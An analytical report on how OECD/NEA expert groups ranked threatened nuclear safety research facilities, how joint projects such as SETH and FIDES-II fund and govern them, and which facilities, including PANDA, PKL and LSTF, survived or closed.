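
A likely reason is that VULCANO had a close substitute. The American MCCI facility was rated "high" on the same two issues, could also use real core materials, and was due to operate until 2009. VULCANO also addressed none of the three issues that the experts thought most urgent in severe-accident research, while MISTRA addressed one of them, the control of combustible gas.

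MISTRA also had a possible substitute in THAI, the German containment vessel, which was secure for the time being and scored at least as well on both of the issues that MISTRA covered. The experts said that the two vessels complemented each other, because THAI could burn hydrogen and MISTRA had detailed instruments for measuring how gas spreads in three dimensions. But PKL and LSTF also differed in useful ways, and the experts treated one as sufficient cover for the other. A recommendation can therefore depend on whether two facilities are considered substitutes or complements, which the scoring method does not determine.

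The treatment of hydrogen research shows the harm this gap caused. The Canadian rigs CTF and LSVCTF had a "high" rating for combustible gas, while MISTRA had a "medium". MISTRA ranked slightly higher overall only because it could also be used to study containment integrity. The experts recommended no action to save the Canadian rigs, even though they were for combustion experiments, which MISTRA could not do because it used helium.

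### The minimum infrastructure

The reviews based these choices on the idea of a minimum infrastructure, the smallest set of facilities that would keep safety research possible for each reactor type. The 2001 group had started with a related idea, "minimum programme needs", as a baseline for research. According to the NEA's 2001 summary, this baseline would show whether essential research still required a threatened facility, although it did not identify which facilities were at risk.

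In 2007 the experts applied the idea to equipment, using a 2004 NEA statement on the research capabilities that countries should maintain. They called for a large integral test facility for each reactor type to support cooling research. They wanted hot cells for fuel research, along with test reactors that could provide both steady irradiation and sudden bursts of power. Severe-accident research needed several kinds of facility, preferably large ones that could use real reactor materials.

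For cooling research, the NEA's 2007 report recalls that the 2001 group had recommended facilities for each major reactor type in North America, Europe and Asia. The 2007 experts considered this no longer practical because of the state of research funding, and proposed a lower minimum of one facility per reactor type worldwide. The 2001 group had anticipated this change by giving the CSNI the longer-term task of assessing whether one major facility per type would be feasible.

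The lower standard left some reactor types with no spare facility. The 2007 monitoring list had three cooling rigs for pressurised-water reactors and two for Russian-designed ones, but only one for current boiling-water reactors (PANDA, in Switzerland) and one for heavy-water reactors (RD-14M, in Canada). A decision by the Swiss or Canadian government to close its rig could therefore take a reactor type below the minimum.

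One rig per type is also too few for some scientific purposes, such as checking a code at several scales. The 2001 specialists gave this as a reason to keep most of the existing facilities, and added that each large rig supports a local group of skilled people, which several locations should have. These are good reasons to want more than one rig per type, but the 2007 group essentially answered that nobody would pay for more. A target that governments will not fund does little to help the CSNI set priorities.

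The group's short-term recommendations did not have to meet the minimum either. PKL and VULCANO, both on the list of critical facilities to monitor after 2007, might have closed by the end of that year. The experts assumed that someone would first act to save the threatened facilities on that list, but they did not extend this assumption to PKL and VULCANO.

### Why the 2021 group stopped scoring

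The 2021 group kept the goal of a minimum infrastructure but did not repeat the detailed ranking. According to the NEA's 2021 report, this was mainly because the 2007 assessment had already established how important and expensive many of the facilities were. The experts also thought most safety issues had changed little. Unless they stated otherwise, they assumed every issue had medium or high safety relevance and needed more research.

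This saved work, but the experts' table of cooling issues still gives the reason for including each issue and the kind of facility it requires. For an accident in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down, for example, the experts specify a rig that can reproduce full power as well as full height and pressure. Such a note is more useful to someone planning an experiment than a rating of "high".

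The old scores are less reliable than they look because they date from 2007 and cannot reflect later changes in the safety issues. According to the same report, some issues, including boron dilution, were largely resolved, while longer plant lifetimes, new reactor designs and the Fukushima accident had added others. The 2021 table of threatened facilities still lists boron dilution among the issues that PKL and LSTF address.

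Some facilities had no earlier score. GALAXIE, a group of French fire-research installations, first appeared on a risk list in 2021, and the 2007 group had not scored any fire facilities. Others had become more important. The Korean rig TROI scored only 0.4 in 2007, but the 2021 experts added it to the monitoring list.

Without scores, the requirement for CSNI action also changed. In 2007 a candidate needed a high score and a medium or high replacement cost. The 2021 review kept the cost requirement but replaced the high score with a requirement that the facility be unique. This was closer to how the experts had already reasoned in 2007, when the lack of an alternative counted for more than the total score in several decisions. But "unique" is a yes-or-no judgement, so it does not help the CSNI choose between two unique facilities.

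The main thing the reviews lost over time was a way to set priorities among facilities. In 2001 the experts ranked three cooling rigs, and in 2007 they chose PANDA over PUMA. In 2021 they named PANDA, PKL and LSTF as threatened and encouraged the CSNI to support joint projects at all three "to the extent possible". They did not say which to support first if there wasn't enough money for all three, although the same report advises against a first-come, first-served policy.

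Readers also can't check the reasoning in the 2021 review as they can in the 2007 one. With the 2007 review, they can recalculate PANDA's score, change a rating they dispute and see how much difference it makes. The 2021 review gives only a description to support its judgement that a facility is essential.

### Experts who judge their own laboratories

Every rating depended on expert judgement, and some of the experts worked for organisations that ran the facilities under review. According to the NEA's 2001 summary, the group's 15 members included two Swiss members from the Paul Scherrer Institute, two from the Japanese atomic energy institute that ran LSTF, and two from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which used RD-14M for its safety studies. Individual experts wrote the technical chapters before the whole group agreed on the recommendations, so the first draft on a subject could come from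 someone whose employer had a stake in it.

Such conflicts are harder to see in later reports. The 2007 report's table of contents shows no membership list, and the 2021 report gives members' names and countries but not their employers.

The 2007 formula limits how much a biased expert could favor one facility. The ratings for relevance and knowledge apply to all facilities, so an expert who inflates them also raises the scores of competing facilities. The rating of the facility itself is easier to exploit. In cooling research, raising it from "medium" to "high" on a single issue can add as much as 0.24 to the facility's score, which is most of the difference between PANDA and PUMA. The closure date may be a more serious weakness, since the people who know it best have an interest in getting their facility onto the risk list.

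The results do not suggest that experts simply rewarded their own employers. In 2001 the group recommended only monitoring for LSTF and RD-14M, because neither was under immediate threat. In 2007 ARTIST, another threatened facility at the Paul Scherrer Institute, received no recommendation. The reasons for preferring PANDA to PUMA included PANDA's size and replacement cost, which outsiders can check. The 2001 group also included staff of the American and British safety regulators, who had an interest in using the research as well as in continuing it. In some areas, the group found that researchers already knew enough. For example, it saw no need for the CSNI to act on how cores degrade in ordinary water-cooled reactors.

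The groups may also have overestimated how many facilities the world needs, and this more general bias is harder to rule out. Nearly everyone in them had a professional interest in nuclear safety research, and nobody had the task of arguing that a facility should close. Members could share this bias even if they disagreed about which facilities to save.

Excluding the operators would also cause problems, because the panel would still depend on their knowledge. Judging that PANDA is more valuable for advanced reactors with passive systems than for current ones requires detailed knowledge of the facility, and outsiders would have to get much of it from the Swiss institute. It would be better for operators to supply the facts and for other members to assign the ratings. The NEA's 2001 and 2007 accounts of the method do not mention such a rule.

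## How a joint project keeps a facility running

A recommendation from the expert groups does not come with funding, so the CSNI raises money for a facility mainly through a joint project. This is a research programme, usually at an existing facility, whose costs and results several countries share for a fixed number of years. The NEA set up the first one in 1958 at the Halden test reactor in Norway. The first devoted entirely to reactor safety followed in 1983, when governments were finding it hard to continue their national programmes without outside support, according to the NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012). It used LOFT, an American integral test facility that had a nuclear core instead of electric heaters.

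### From proposal to agreement

In 2002 the NEA issued guidelines for starting, financing and managing joint projects, and these led to a standard form of agreement. A proposal normally goes through the following steps:

1. The organisation that runs the facility plans a set of experiments, and its government takes the proposal to the CSNI.
2. If the CSNI endorses the proposal, experts from member countries meet to comment on the plan and indicate whether their countries might join.
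3. A CSNI working group in the relevant field reviews the proposal. The committee may also ask its Programme Review Group for an opinion.
4. NEA staff draft an agreement, and the facility's operator supplies a technical annex describing the tests.
5. The NEA formally invites member countries to take part.
6. The participants form a management board, which can change the test programme and decide how to spend the money as results come in.

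The NEA considers recruiting enough participants a critical step. Every government has a limited budget, so the host has to persuade other governments that they share the problem and that its facility is the best place to study it. After that, the participants are responsible for the project, and the NEA provides administrative and technical support.

ROSAU, a recent example, began as a proposal by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for five years of tests on what happens when molten core material pours into a flooded cavity below the reactor vessel. Experts met in Paris in September 2018 to discuss the plan for six experiments on how the melt spreads under water and five on how it cools and attacks concrete, according to the Slovenian Jožef Stefan Institute's *Expert meeting on OECD / NEA ROSAU project proposal* (2018). The project ran from 2019 to 2024, according to the NEA's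 *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*.

### Who pays, and how much

The host country typically pays half the cost of the programme, and the other participants divide the rest in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP). NEA staff presented this as the standard rule at the ROSAU meeting. ROSAU's proposed budget was $9.9 million, so the United States, as host, would pay $4.95 million. A country with a tenth of the non-host participants' combined GDP would pay $495,000, or about $99,000 a year.

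The NEA calculated averages for its joint projects up to 2011, leaving out the three most expensive (Halden, LOFT and Cabri). The average project lasted four years and cost about EUR 4 million. Durations ranged from three to six years, and costs from EUR 1 million to EUR 9 million. The average project had 15 participants: seven safety organisations, six research organisations and two from industry.

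For the projects under way in 2011, the cost depended heavily on the kind of facility. The budgets below come from NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011), and the yearly figures are those budgets divided by project length.

| Project | Subject | Mandate | Budget (EUR million) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-2 | Behaviour of radioactive iodine | 2011–2014 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ROSA-2 | Cooling accidents, at Japan's LSTF | 2009–2012 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
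| PKL-2 | Cooling accidents, at PKL in Germany | 2008–2011 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| PRISME-2 | Spread of fire and smoke between rooms | 2011–2016 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Cabri | Fuel in a sudden burst of power, in a French test reactor | 2000–2015 | About 74 | About 5 |
| Halden | Fuel, materials and control rooms, at a Norwegian test reactor | 2009–2011 | About 43 | About 14 |

In an average project with the usual split, the participants other than the host together contribute about EUR 0.5 million a year. PANDA alone cost between $1 million and $2 million a year to run in 2007, so a joint project probably covers only part of a large rig's upkeep, and the host has to pay the rest. The foreign contributions may be worth more to a laboratory as an argument than as income, because it can tell its own government that a dozen other countries are willing to pay for the data.

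A much larger budget does not guarantee that a facility will stay open. Ten countries took part in the LOFT project, which cost about $100 million and carried out eight experiments between 1983 and 1985. The participants considered the facility irreplaceable, but the NEA concluded that the project "was not able to provide a route for its further retention".

### Votes, withdrawals and rights to the data

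The NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* (FIDES-II) contains detailed rules for a current joint project. It took effect in October 2022 and covers experiments at several test reactors, so its structure is more elaborate than a single-rig project would need. The 28 organisations it lists as initial members come from 14 countries and the European Commission.

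Each member has one representative on the governing board, which tries to decide by consensus. If someone objects, a decision needs the approval of members that contribute at least two thirds of the money, so a small contributor cannot block ordinary spending. Admitting a new member, changing the project's purpose and changing members' contributions all require unanimity, so the other members cannot make a small contributor pay more.

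Members can leave with six months' notice, and must withdraw if they lose their funding and can find no alternative. The agreement is explicitly not an international agreement between states. The foreign contributions an operator expects are therefore less secure than the length of the project suggests.

The organisations behind each FIDES-II experiment own its results, and other members may use them for their own research and development. Outsiders must wait for a non-disclosure period to end, by default nine years after the agreement took effect, although the board can choose a different period. In most joint projects, the wait lasts until about three years after the project ends, and people who work for organisations in NEA countries can then ask for the data.

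This delay gives countries a reason to contribute, especially if they need the results soon, as when a regulator has a licensing decision due in two years. Countries with no urgent need can reasonably wait, because if a project lasts the average four years, non-participants can get the data for free about seven years after it starts. But participants also get to influence the tests, and some projects leave one or two experiments at the end for them to define.

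### Conditions for support

A facility at risk of closure can attract international support only if it can be used to address problems that matter to potential users and if their requests can be combined into a workable programme. The CSNI does not regard the threat of closure as a sufficient reason for a joint project. It endorsed the principle that "needs come first" in the NEA's *CSNI Collective Statement on Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2008), which followed the 2007 review.

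The committee also wants industry to take part. In the NEA's *Collective Statement on Major Nuclear Safety Research Facilities and Programmes at Risk*, issued in 2001, it argued that working with companies would spread costs, avoid duplicated research and make programmes more open. This advice is followed in FIDES-II, whose members include the French electricity company EDF, the reactor manufacturer Framatome and Westinghouse's Swedish company. Industry has been a minor participant in many other projects, and some had no industrial members.

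Joint projects compete for the same national research budgets, so a new project can displace a better one. For this reason, the CSNI said in 2008 that it would have to examine further proposals carefully for priority, cost and benefit. The 2021 group addressed the same problem when it advised against a first-come, first-served policy, under which a facility whose funding runs out first could receive money that a more important one will need a year later.

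The last condition is a commitment from the host, and the CSNI will not take the host's place. The rules of FIDES-II suggest why. Under the NEA's statute, the participants in a joint project pay for the work. Each facility's operator is responsible for obeying the host country's laws, and all members bear their own legal liabilities. The NEA acts as secretariat and manages the contributions, for which it charges the project a fee. The CSNI is a committee of national experts, with no staff to run a test reactor and no budget to demolish one. If it took over a facility, its member governments would have to share an open-ended cost that the host had decided not to bear, and other hosts might ask for the same help.

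### Centres of excellence

The 2001 review also proposed "centres of excellence", and the CSNI adopted a broad definition in its collective statement that year. A centre could be an internationally recognised team that runs a major facility, if several countries agree to support it for a reasonable period. It could also be a research programme on a major topic that countries use to maintain their skills. The NEA added that a network of experts and facilities, or a data bank with the specialists who maintain it, might also qualify.

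A joint project has a contract, a list of tests, a budget and an end date. A centre of excellence is a longer-term role for a team or programme, and a series of joint projects could be one way to pay for it. The two overlap because the CSNI's definition of a centre includes joint undertakings at a major facility.

The CSNI recommended setting up centres without delay but foresaw difficulties, such as maintaining continuous funding and moving researchers between countries. It also insisted that a centre should not encourage a country to give up its own facility and rely on a foreign one for information. This condition protected countries from depending on a single source but ruled out much of the potential saving, because a shared centre saves most when participants close their duplicate facilities.

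Two of the proposed centres led to ordinary joint projects. The 2001 group had proposed a centre for the contact between molten fuel and water. The CSNI responded with SERENA, which began as a programme to assess computer codes and later became a joint project with experiments at two rigs, KROTOS and TROI. The group had also proposed a centre for the chemistry of iodine and other fission products, which eventually led to a joint project that the Canadian company AECL had suggested. According to the NEA's dates, neither set of experiments began before 2007.

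### SETH: a project built around PANDA and PKL

The threatened cooling rigs received help much sooner. The CSNI had the 2001 group's recommendations in 1999, two years before publication, and the SESAR Thermal-hydraulics project, or SETH, began in April 2001. Operators usually start by offering a programme, but for SETH the committee asked the operators of PANDA and PKL for proposals. They followed the priorities in the review and then discussed their proposals with experts from member countries.

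Fifteen countries took part, including the two hosts, Germany and Switzerland, and the budget for both rigs was $4.7 million. The NEA gives no breakdown by country, but if the hosts paid the usual half, the other 13 countries contributed about $2.35 million. The PKL part lasted just over four years and the PANDA part almost six, so the foreign contribution would have averaged roughly $235,000 a year for each rig.

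PKL's main subject was boron dilution, the risk that water with too little boron could reach the core and restart the chain reaction. The cooling water normally contains dissolved boric acid. After a small pipe break, this water may boil in the core and condense in the steam generators, the heat exchangers that normally remove heat from the reactor. The steam leaves most of the boron behind, so the condensed water contains very little. It can collect in a low bend in the pipes, and if natural circulation restarts, it may move towards the core.

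Four PKL tests reproduced this sequence with real boric acid and instruments to measure its concentration. The researchers found that a slug cannot be larger than the volume of the bend plus part of the pipe leading to it from the steam generator. Pronounced slugs reached the reactor vessel only from cooling loops that were not receiving emergency water. The NEA concluded that boron dilution can occur in specific circumstances but does not impair safety.

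In another test, the researchers simulated the failure of the system that removes decay heat from a shut-down reactor whose cooling loops are partly drained. They studied how a steam generator on standby could take over.

At PANDA, researchers studied how gases move through a containment during a severe accident. Overheated cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which is more dangerous if it gathers in one place than if it mixes with the surrounding gas. The team injected steam, or steam mixed with helium as a substitute for hydrogen, into PANDA's large connected vessels. Some tests produced plumes that rose freely or along a wall, and others horizontal jets. A mass spectrometer with 40 sampling ports recorded where the gases went, and a camera-based technique measured the speed of the flow.

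The PANDA tests produced measurements for checking codes, but no single conclusion about plant safety comparable to the one from the PKL tests. Older containment codes treat a room as one or a few well-mixed volumes, so they can miss a layer of hydrogen under the ceiling. Newer codes divide the room into a fine three-dimensional grid, but analysts need equally detailed measurements to validate them. The NEA judged the PANDA data good enough for this purpose.

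Preparations for SETH were extensive, so the main series of experiments did not start until 2004, three years into the project. After further delays, the management board extended the PANDA part to the end of 2006, and the final report came out in April 2007. The project kept the rig and its team occupied throughout, but a regulator with an urgent question about hydrogen would have had to decide without the results.

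### Why SPES was not saved

The 2001 group had recommended three rigs for joint projects, but SETH used only two. The NEA attributes the omission of the third, the Italian rig SPES, to "no host country support" in a table that lists the group's recommendations alongside the CSNI's responses.

The group had ranked SPES third, behind PANDA and PKL, but the ranking did not decide the matter. Even if other countries had offered to pay half the cost of a programme there, SPES would still have needed Italian money for the other half and an Italian organisation to staff and maintain it. Italy took part in SETH, so it was willing to join research on cooling accidents at German and Swiss rigs while giving no support to its own, which is a sensible choice for a country that wants the data more than the facility.

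The international experts who ranked the facilities could judge how useful the SPES rig was to other countries, but the decision to keep it open depended on its value to Italy. Nobody could use SPES for new experiments in SETH, but its existing measurements remained useful. Researchers at PSB, a Russian rig, later ran a test that matched earlier ones at SPES and three other facilities so that analysts could compare the results.

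### Do rescue projects buy experiments that nobody needs?

A project designed to save a facility may include experiments for the wrong reason. The operator needs work for its staff, and the CSNI wants the rig to survive, so both have an incentive to find some question that can be studied on the rig. The money might do more good at a facility that is not at risk of closure.

The history of the ROSA project makes this a reasonable worry. According to the NEA, CSNI members set out to define an experimental programme after Japan's LSTF came under threat of closure. The programme was meant to address topics of common interest and help maintain the rig.

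In the 2007 review, the experts considered the German rig QUENCH worth preserving, but they would support it only if Germany showed that further tests would produce useful new information. The risk of losing the rig did not count as a justification for the experiments.

The CSNI's 2008 statement also relies on scrutiny by the countries that pay. If a host proposes pointless tests, other countries can decline to join, and participants who lose confidence can change the programme through the management board. FIDES-II members have used this power. Belgian and French organisations planned to heat fuel rods in a Belgian test reactor until the centre of the fuel began to melt. In 2023 the project's technical advisers recommended a checkpoint after some early tests, and the NEA records that the governing board agreed. At the checkpoint, members will reassess whether to continue.

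This safeguard is weaker than it looks because joining a joint project is cheap. A country may pay $100,000 a year to keep its analysts in practice or stay in touch with colleagues abroad, even if it has little use for the data. Its participation shows that the project is worth that much to it, but not that the experiments were the best use of several million dollars.

The evidence from SETH is fairly favourable. Boron dilution was a real safety question for the countries still investigating it, although the United States considered it resolved through changes to emergency procedures. The NEA's *Collective Statement Concerning Nuclear Safety Research* points out that countries differ in how they rank research and decide when to end it, so a test that one regulator considers unnecessary may be important to another. A follow-up project at PKL then answered the remaining questions, and the NEA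 considered the issue closed from an experimental point of view.

After that, the participants proposed to keep using PKL to study other cooling problems. They may have found a good rig and had more questions to investigate with it, or the project's success may have created a group of people with an interest in continuing. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is right, partly because insiders wrote the assessments. A former CSNI chairman and a former chairman of its Programme Review Group wrote the NEA's 2012 review of the benefits of joint projects.

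Operators keep their skills by running experiments, and a working rig with an experienced team can help answer questions that nobody has yet asked. On this view, moderately useful tests can be worth funding if they keep a very useful facility available. This is a better defence of joint projects than claiming that every test was necessary. But participants should then openly assess whether keeping the rig is worth the cost, based on how likely they are to need it and what it would cost to replace.

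Comparing proposals with a common list of needs would also help. The 2007 group tried to do this with its scores, but its successors dropped the scores. Participants in a week-long review of joint projects in January 2023 recommended a research roadmap that would set priorities worldwide and within each technical area, according to an NEA summary (2024). Such a roadmap would let a country see what it would give up by joining a rescue.

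### Paying for access instead

The EU-funded OFFERR project supports facilities by helping researchers gain access to them. Its experiments start with a user who needs somewhere to study a question, whereas a rescue project such as SETH starts with a facility that needs a programme.

Funding for access therefore answers the objection about unneeded experiments more directly, because a facility that no researcher wants to use receives nothing. It can also help laboratories too small to justify an agreement among a dozen governments. A single user does not have to wait for those governments to agree on a common programme.

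Access by separate users is less suitable for keeping a large rig open. PANDA needed about three years of preparation before its main SETH experiments, and few individual users could plan or pay for work on that scale. The operator also has to employ its staff between visits, without knowing whether anyone will need the rig next year.

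## What happened to the facilities on the lists

In 2007 the NEA's experts warned that 12 facilities might close by the end of that year. Five had closed by 2021, and a sixth, the German cooling rig PKL, closed in 2024. Some of the remaining facilities had help from the CSNI and others did not, so comparing their histories is a rough test of whether the lists and joint projects made a difference.

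### The record

The first table lists every facility that the experts considered threatened in at least one review. Most of the older entries come from the NEA's 2021 report. The cooling and containment projects now under way appear in a 2026 plan for co-ordinating future research, *NEA Advanced Thermal-Hydraulic Experiment for Nuclear Analysis and Safety (NEA/ATHENA) Framework*, by Adorni, Bajorek and colleagues. The year in brackets is the date of the latest report on each facility, so a facility marked 2021 may have closed since.

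| Facility | Threatened in | Response | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA (Switzerland) | 2001, 2007, 2021 | SETH, SETH-2, HYMERES and later joint projects | In use, with a project planned to 2030 (2026) |
| PKL (Germany) | 2001, 2007, 2021 | SETH and a series of later joint projects | Closed in 2024 |
| SPES (Italy) | 2001 | No project, for lack of a host | Absent from later lists |
| RASPLAV (Russia) | 2001 | MASCA joint project | Project active (2007) |
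| MACE (United States) | 2001 | MCCI joint project, then ROSAU | Replaced by a new rig for ROSAU |
| FARO (European Commission, Italy) | 2001 | SERENA programme, at other rigs | Closed by 2007 |
| KROTOS (France) | 2001 | SERENA programme | On the monitoring list (2021) |
| LSTF, also called ROSA (Japan) | After 2001, and 2021 | ROSA joint projects | Open, as a partner rig for current projects (2026) |
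| APEX and PUMA (United States) | 2007 | No CSNI action | Operating (2021) |
| PHEBUS (France) | 2007 | Experts asked France to propose a programme | Closed by 2021 |
| CTF and LSVCTF (Canada) | 2007 | No recommendation | Closed by 2021 |
| ARTIST (Switzerland) | 2007 | No recommendation | Closed by 2021 |
| COMET (Germany) | 2007 | No recommendation | Closed by 2021 |
| VULCANO (France) | 2007 | National and EU projects | In use (2021) |
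| MISTRA (France) | 2007 | Experts asked for a joint project | In a joint project, SYSTHER (2026) |
| QUENCH (Germany) | 2007, 2021 | QUENCH-ATF joint project | Open, with plans to run until 2022 (2021) |
| THAI (Germany) | 2021 | THEMIS joint projects | In use, with a project to 2029 (2026) |
| VERDON and CHROMIA (France) | 2021 | ESTER joint project | Open (2021) |
| GALAXIE (France) | 2021 | PRISME joint projects | Open (2021) |

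VERDON heats fuel to study which radioactive substances escape at high temperature, and researchers use CHROMIA to follow such substances through the cooling circuit and the containment. GALAXIE is a group of fire-research rigs. One has five rooms joined by a ventilation network, so researchers can follow heat and smoke between them. Another is a single 400-cubic-metre room for fires of up to 5 megawatts. As of 2021, the operators' plans for individual GALAXIE rigs ended between 2021 and 2025.

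The experts also asked the CSNI to monitor facilities that seemed safe from closure for the time being. The second table shows what happened to those that were never on a risk list while they were open.

| Outcome | Facilities on a monitoring list only |
|---|---|
| Closed | Halden (Norway, 2018), NRU (Canada, 2018), RD-14M (Canada, 2019), JMTR (Japan), LSCF (Canada), probably PROTEUS (Switzerland) |
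| Out of reach for NEA projects | MIR and PSB-VVER (Russia) |
| In current NEA projects (2026) | ATLAS (Korea), PACTEL (Finland), RBHT (United States) |
| Open in 2021 | CABRI (France), BR-2 and VENUS (Belgium), LVR-15 and LR-0 (Czech Republic), NSRR and KUCA (Japan), TREAT and ATR (United States), ZED-2 (Canada), MCT and TROI (Korea) |
| Status unclear | Fuel Channel Safety Facility and MFMI (Canada) |

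### How many closed

According to the NEA's 2007 report, about 35 per cent of the facilities in the 2001 review's core areas had shut down. The report's summary gives the period as five years and its introduction as six, so an average of 7 or 8 per cent of the remaining facilities closed each year. At that rate, half of the original facilities would have closed within eight to ten years. The experts accepted that some closures were appropriate, but thought the rate was high enough to justify watching the remaining facilities closely.

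Facilities on the 2007 monitoring list closed at a slower rate. At least six of the 29 had closed by 2021, or seven counting PROTEUS, a zero-power reactor missing from the Nuclear Science Committee's later list of surviving facilities. Seven closures in 14 years is about 2 per cent a year. The comparison makes the monitoring list look better than it should, because the 35 per cent covers every facility in the core areas, while the 29 were those that the experts considered critical and governments had most reason to keep. By 2026 PKL had also closed and two Russian facilities were inaccessible, so about a third of the list was no longer available for NEA projects.

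Facilities on the 2007 risk list closed more often than those only on the monitoring list. By 2021, five of the 12 on the risk list had closed, compared with six of the 23 others. The experts therefore had some success in identifying the weaker facilities, but the numbers are small, and the forecast was for closure within two years, while these figures cover fourteen.

A count of closures also leaves out new facilities. Researchers can use Korea's AEOLUS, a scaled-down steam generator, to study some of the questions about radioactive particles that they used to study at ARTIST. Finland has a rig called MOTEL that resembles a NuScale reactor. Korea is commissioning another rig for its own small reactor, the i-SMR, and plans tests of the whole system in 2027. Even with these additions, the NEA's *Strategic Roadmap for Nuclear Reactor Safety Research* (2025) describes a growing mismatch between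 research needs and available facilities. The mismatch is growing partly because governments want to license many new designs, which adds to the research needs.

### The five facilities that the CSNI saved

The 2007 experts credited the CSNI with preserving five key facilities between 2000 and 2006. They appear to have meant PANDA and PKL, which shared the SETH project; LSTF, which had the ROSA project; and RASPLAV and MACE, two facilities for research on molten cores, which each had a separate project. The 2021 group repeated the claim, writing that the committee had kept a number of facilities active "that would otherwise have been lost".

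Both groups reported to the committee they credited, and neither could observe what would have happened without it. It is easier to check what happened to the five facilities. PANDA is still in use, and LSTF is open, although the NEA (2024), in its summary of a week-long review of joint projects, expected it to close in the near future. PKL is gone. Argonne National Laboratory used a new rig, with some of the old components and expertise, for the latest American tests on molten core and concrete. RASPLAV's successor project was still active in 2007. The projects therefore delayed closures, in some cases by a long time. PKL, for example, operated for more than twenty years after the first published warning.

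Foreign money alone is unlikely to have kept these rigs open. If the hosts of SETH paid the usual half, foreign partners would have covered only about 12 to 24 per cent of PANDA's running costs. A contribution of this size could persuade an undecided government to keep a facility open, but probably not one that had already decided to close it.

### Would they have survived anyway?

APEX and PUMA survived without the CSNI, "presumably" because of strong industry support, according to the 2021 group. The experts had recommended nothing for VULCANO either, but it survived because national and EU projects continued to use it.

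Industry support may last only as long as a company needs the data. NuScale's test rig at Oregon State University, now called NIST-2, went on standby in 2023 after supporting the company's latest application for design approval. It was never on a risk list. Adorni and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for reactivation under a joint project. Governments would then help pay for the rig, which NuScale no longer needs full-time.

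Other facilities were lost because they lacked support in their host countries. The experts recommended SPES in 2001, but it had no Italian support. RD-14M, the Canadian heavy-water rig, was on the 2007 list of critical facilities. Its operator consulted Canadian industry and the regulator, and neither identified an outstanding issue that justified keeping it. The rig closed in 2019.

The Canadians may well have been right about current needs, but the closure left no NEA country with a large cooling rig for heavy-water reactors. That is below the experts' minimum. The 2021 group added Korea's MCT to the monitoring list, but MCT covers only the cooling of the moderator, the heavy water that surrounds the fuel channels.

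The fate of the 12 facilities on the 2007 risk list modestly supports the CSNI's approach. Three of the four facilities that the experts wanted to preserve were still open in 2021, compared with four of the eight for which they recommended nothing. PANDA and MISTRA, the only two for which they requested joint projects, are in NEA projects today. But a joint project needs a host that will pay about half the cost, so projects tend to go to facilities whose governments already support them, and some of these would have survived on that support alone.

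Which facilities stayed open matched their versatility more closely than it matched the experts' recommendations. CTF, LSVCTF, ARTIST and COMET could each help with only one of the safety issues the experts had listed, and all four closed. The other eight could each help with at least two, and all except PHEBUS were open in 2021. This is probably because the operator of a versatile facility can find new work when a contract ends, whereas a facility built for one question is hard to justify once its owner considers the question settled. The experts also favoured versatile facilities in their recommendations, so the effect of a recommendation is hard to separate from the effect of being useful.

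After 2007, PKL had one joint project after another, although the experts had recommended nothing for it. Its operator kept proposing experiments and other countries kept paying for them, so a recommendation turned out to be unnecessary.

LSTF is better evidence that the committee's approach works. The 2001 group had only asked the CSNI to monitor LSTF, but the ROSA project followed when the facility came under threat, and by 2007 the facility was no longer at immediate risk of closure. Monitoring led to action between reviews, as the experts had intended.

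On this evidence, joint projects probably made the most difference where a host wanted to keep a facility but struggled to justify the whole cost at home. PANDA is a plausible example. However, these accounts all come from the NEA or from people involved in its research. A host's own budget records would be stronger evidence if they showed, for example, that a ministry agreed to another four years of funding because foreign partners had signed up.

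### How PKL closed

The CSNI had repeated opportunities to act on PKL, which experts listed as threatened in all three reviews and which hosted international projects for most of the period. The last project to run new tests there, ETHARINUS, began in October 2020 and also used the Finnish rig PACTEL. Researchers who met in January 2023 to review the NEA's joint projects expected PKL to close in 2024. The closure began in April 2024, five months before ETHARINUS was due to end, according to *Towards a more integrated approach to safety research in thermal-hydraulic processes*.

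Framatome owned the rig, but the NEA's announcement does not give the company's reasons. Germany had shut down its last power reactors a year earlier, which may have weakened the case for keeping the rig. In its 2024 summary, the NEA says the main threat to research facilities in general is financial. It also reports that the government bodies that pay for most joint projects were worried about their budgets and did not expect to join more projects if that meant spending more.

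The PKL rig has closed, but it is still listed among the facilities of SYSTHER, the project that followed ETHARINUS. SYSTHER held its first meetings in October 2025 with nearly 60 participants from 14 countries, according to the NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety*. The NEA's *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)* explains that the project has five facilities and that, for PKL, Framatome proposed to contribute 15 experiments it had already carried out. In June 2026 the project's members were still reviewing the PKL programme alongside the programmes of rigs that can run new tests, according to the NEA's *SYSTHER Joint Project advances experimental and analytical activities*.

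The new experiments in SYSTHER take place elsewhere. Finland's LUT University proposed five tests across three rigs: PACTEL, MOTEL and PASI, which is designed to study cooling systems that work without pumps. The NEA describes LUT as one of the few laboratories left in Europe with significant capabilities for this kind of research. The fifth facility is the French rig MISTRA.

For large tests on pressurised-water reactors, researchers now depend mainly on Asia. Korea's ATLAS has a joint project from 2025 to 2028. Adorni and colleagues suggest that LSTF could reduce the impact of losing PKL. The 2007 experts gave LSTF the same role when they decided that PKL needed no rescue. LSTF dates from 1985, and as recently as 2024 the NEA expected to lose it as well. That forecast may have been premature. The NEA's *Inside JAEA's LSTF* reports that participants in an NEA workshop toured the rig in December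 2025, and the 2026 plan includes it as a partner for both ATLAS and SYSTHER, although a funded series of tests would be stronger evidence of its future.

### Why test reactors are harder to save

Joint projects have been least successful at keeping test reactors open. In 2007 the experts put PHEBUS on the risk list and Halden, NRU and JMTR on the monitoring list. All four have since closed. The NEA attributes the loss of PHEBUS, Halden and NRU to national decisions. It describes the closures of Halden and NRU, both in 2018, as a significant worldwide loss for fuel and materials testing.

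Test reactors cost far more than other facilities. Halden's joint programme had a budget of about EUR 14 million a year between 2009 and 2011. Adorni and colleagues estimate that all the NEA's current cooling and containment projects, which use about a dozen facilities, have a combined budget of about EUR 6.25 million a year, less than half of Halden's even before adjusting for inflation.

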